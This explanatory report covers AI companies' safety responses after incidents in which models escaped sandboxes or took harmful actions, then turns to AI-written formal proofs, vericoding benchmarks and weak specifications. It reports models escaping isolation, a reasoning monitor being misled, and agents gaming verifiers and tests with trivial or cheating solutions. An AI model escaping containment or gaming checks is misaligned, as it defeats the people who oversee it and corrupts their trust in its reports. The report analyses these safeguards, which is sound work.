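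Both companies responded with costly measures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved dangerous tests to stronger sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and had its own models try to escape from them. It also built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

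OpenAI said in August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

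By November OpenAI had organised its safeguards around alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI now trains models offline and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a further delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He adds that no incident prompted this, so the delay shows that Anthropic will give up time for safety, but not that accidents made it do so.

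None of these remedies was a formal proof.

### Why the companies chose other remedies

Part of the explanation is that proof was not suited to every failure. Nobody has defined recklessness exactly enough for an engineer to verify that Claude avoids it, so Anthropic could only measure the behaviour. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

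Isolation is different, because an engineer can state the property in one line:

□ ¬(data from the sandbox reaches the internet)

Even so, a simple check could have prevented Anthropic's accidents without a proof. Someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test environment and discovered the mistake in seconds. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to check the configuration before every evaluation. A verified sandbox might not have helped, since a proof about the sandbox's code usually assumes that people have configured it correctly. ARIA excludes misconfiguration from its argument for the same reason.

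OpenAI's accident is a better case for proof. According to Anthropic's account, the models escaped from a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, the kind of fault that the seL4 proof rules out in a kernel. But companies could not buy a verified replacement. The software that isolates a modern AI experiment is much larger than seL4, and they needed to resume work within weeks. ARIA's projects on containing agents may eventually supply such a product, and whether AI companies install it would be a much fairer test of demand.

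Anthropic also found that one of the alternatives, a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. A verified gate that simply blocks outgoing data can't be misled by a model's reasoning. But Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its tests, which makes the extra protection from a proof harder to sell.

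A few months is also a short time to judge by, since Intel took about 15 years to get from its division bug to the Core i7 proofs. OpenAI's 20% overhead gives it a continuing reason to look for safeguards with less overhead, much as the cost of unit tests encouraged Airbus to try proofs. The savings would be limited, though, because a proof that an agent can't leave its sandbox doesn't show that the code it writes there is safe to use.

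## Proofs written by AI systems

The seL4 kernel and its proof took about 25 person-years. AI systems can now write longer proofs in a few days, which removes much of the labour that made formal methods expensive. Someone still has to state exactly what the program should do, and that is now harder than writing the proof.

### Write, check and try again

"Vericoding" means having a language model write a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used a simple loop:

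1. The model receives a specification with gaps where the code and the proof belong.
2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script searches the answer for known tricks, such as Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.
4. The verifier checks the completed file.
5. If either check fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five times in all.

Suppose a hospital wants to know the highest charge among its delivery robots. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the finished answer could look like this:

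```
method HighestCharge(c: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |c| > 0
  ensures m in c
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |c| ==> c[i] <= m
{
  m := c[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |c|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |c|
    invariant m in c
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> c[i] <= m
  {
    if c[k] > m { m := c[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines are the specification. The list of readings must not be empty, the result m must be one of the readings, and no reading may be higher than m. The code starts with the first reading and replaces it whenever it finds a higher one.

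Suppose the model's first attempt leaves out the three "invariant" lines. The code works, but Dafny rejects it because Dafny doesn't run the loop and needs the invariants to state what stays true on every pass. The error message points to the lines that Dafny couldn't prove, and the model adds the invariants. Dafny then proves that they hold before the loop starts and that each pass preserves them. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the last invariant covers every reading.

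Language models suit this work because a bad guess costs little. The verifier rejects it and the model tries again.

### From single functions to whole projects

Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested nine models, without any special training, on those that passed quality checks.

| Language | Specifications published | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
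|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | 2,334 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 18% | 27% |

The Lean rates leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models solved 42%. Lean was probably harder because it needs more detailed proofs and because most of the Lean in the models' training data was mathematics. On an older Dafny test, where the model is given the program and only has to complete the proof, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025.

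Most of these tasks involved one short function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a much harder test in Lean, with 43 projects based on real software. The projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and an agent has to write all the code and all the proofs. In 90 minutes per project, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and finished 27 of the 43 projects.

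The gap between those two figures matters because an unproved specification may hide a real bug. The failures were also concentrated in certain projects, with nine of the 16 unfinished projects having more than ten specifications left to prove. The hardest specifications depended on facts about the whole project, which an agent had to discover and prove before it could use them. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

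### Mathematics in days

Recent mathematics shows how fast AI can write proofs when the task is clear. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a version of the proof checked in Lean the next day. OpenAI announced the result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

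Other examples suggest this speed is no longer exceptional. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of Lean. Two months later, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. As recently as May, Meta's similar effort to translate 26 textbooks had been full of errors.

An individual can now do this too. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes translating a major theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours. The result was 414,000 lines, about twice as long as the seL4 proof. Armstrong, a mathematician, recommends one or two $200 AI subscriptions and uses up to 12 agents at a time, directed by another agent. A cheap model writes much of the Lean code and gets about 80% of it right, and better models repair the rest. The agents first write the most important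 statements in Lean, then "freeze" them so that no agent can make its task easier by changing the theorem.

These line counts aren't a fair measure of progress on software. AI systems may write much longer proofs than people would, and mathematicians had usually worked out the argument already. Mathematicians also mostly agree on what a famous theorem says, whereas many programs have no exact specification.

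Even in mathematics, a claim that Lean has checked a proof needs some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement. But the checking is worthwhile. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. Three of the papers have since been retracted by their authors because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

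### Software verified by AI

The largest software project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of seL4's. However, they cover less of each program's behaviour than seL4's proofs do, because a library can be secure and still give wrong answers.

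The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with many generated inputs. Anthropic describes part of the work as turning tests into proofs. This is a sensible start, since a test already contains some information about what its author wanted the code to do.

Theorem reduced human labour most on a translation project. Its *lf-lean* describes how AI converted all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq, another proof assistant, into Lean. This took about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Writing the specification took unusually little work because every translation had to meet the same condition, that the new statement means the same as the old one. Theorem could define that condition once and check it automatically for each statement. A team writing new software has to specify each function separately.

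Where the specification needed more thought, people saved less time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that verifying the mathematics behind VEIL, one of the company's designs, took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it. The work exposed a bug. Succinct also found mistakes in the definitions that the proof relied on. One mistake had weakened a theorem, but Claude had proved the paper's stronger version, even though the weaker one would have been easier.

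At the other extreme, Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, let AI agents choose and write the specifications as well. With almost no human work, the agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that the method is useful. The number of theorems is weaker evidence, because an agent can prove many true facts about a program without proving the ones its users care about.

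AI can also extend a proof to parts of the system that engineers used to assume were correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about everything that one compiled Linux program does when it runs, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Experts still had to guide the models.

But any proof leaves something unverified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified compression program with generated inputs. The tests exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover.

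### What a weak specification allows

Suppose an engineer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that the result must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is in ascending order. The table shows how many conditions the engineer has to add to rule out every wrong answer for the list [3, 1, 2].

| Specification | A wrong answer that still meets it |
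|---|---|
| The result is in ascending order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Every number in it also appears in the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Each number appears exactly as often as in the input | None |

Human programmers would be unlikely to write a sorting function that always returns an empty list, because they know what sorting is for. A language model has probably learned this too, but the verifier accepts any program that meets the specification, and the one that always returns an empty list is the easiest to verify.

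Some gaps are harder to notice. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is important, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Models sometimes met the weak specifications with trivial answers.

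Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ran an earlier vericoding method with Claude Opus 4.7 and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any "ensures" line, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the separate specification. For most of them, Dafny had checked such things as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answers were right. The method's own example had no "ensures" line, so the models were probably copying it. Most of the programs also passed ordinary tests, but the acceptance rate was a bad measure of how much had been proved.

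Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires each program to have a specification that the proof refers to. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs for one set of problems failed hidden tests, as did 15% for another set. Some of these failures may come from faults in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

The second set of problems also allowed a direct check of the specifications, which the AI had written from descriptions in ordinary language. Each specification was tested on some right and wrong answers to see whether it accepted only the right ones. Of 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, 535 (41%) passed the full set of checks, including those on the specification. The other programs may well work, but their proofs aren't reliable evidence that they do.

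Models also try to get around the verifier. In the test by Ye and colleagues, graders rejected the best agent's work as cheating in 14% of its remaining failures, or about 2% of all the specifications. Engineers can block most known tricks by freezing the specification and rejecting any proof that adds new assumptions.

Proofs can't stop an agent from doing something the specification allows. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. They then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithm. The new programs gave correct answers, but the specifications didn't require them to be fast.

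AI can help find some faulty specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. A weak specification is harder to detect this way because many programs can meet it. A model can suggest wrong answers for a person to consider, but it may overlook the same requirement the person missed.

### A forecast of mainstream use

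In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). His reasons were that proofs would become much cheaper, that people would need a way to trust AI-written code without reading it, and that an exact checker would make up for the imprecision of language models. He expected the main limit to become culture rather than technology.

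His forecast about cost, which Omohundro had also made, came true within a year. Kleppmann acknowledged that the challenge would then move to writing the right specification, but he thought this vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. It does take far less effort, but the error rates above suggest that it is also easy to get a specification wrong.

Another objection follows from Kleppmann's own account of why developers had avoided proofs. For most software, he wrote, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost. Cheaper proofs change this comparison, but users still bear their share of the losses. A company that loses little from its bugs may not want even a cheap proof, particularly if its engineers have to write and check the specification.

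Two projects offer some evidence of new use. A presentation by Lean (2026) quotes an engineer who works on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, as saying the team verifies code faster than it can write it. A team at Google is building a tool that lets programmers put Lean specifications in the comments of "unsafe" Rust code, which accounts for about two thirds of the security flaws in Rust software.

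AI also helps with proof maintenance, which earlier users had called a major barrier. When Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, verified part of the Move programming language in 39,000 lines of Lean, Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

These projects involve cryptography, programming languages and low-level code, where people already had good reasons to pay for proofs. Formal verification has become cheaper for software that already suited it, which is only weak evidence that it is becoming mainstream. The work on 123 libraries was a research project, so it doesn't show that the libraries' maintainers wanted proofs. A better test will be whether the maintainers update the proofs as the code changes.

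### More code than people can review

Kleppmann's second reason, the need to trust code that nobody has read, is becoming more pressing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. They reached the target after about nine months of using the tools. Reviewers then had more proposed changes to read, and the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

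Some projects have responded to the pressure by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

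A shortage of reviewers makes automatic checking more necessary, but proof is only one option. A company can also run more tests, have a second AI review the code, or accept the risk. In He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the company had little obvious reason to pay for anything stronger. Tests can miss serious faults, though. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests.
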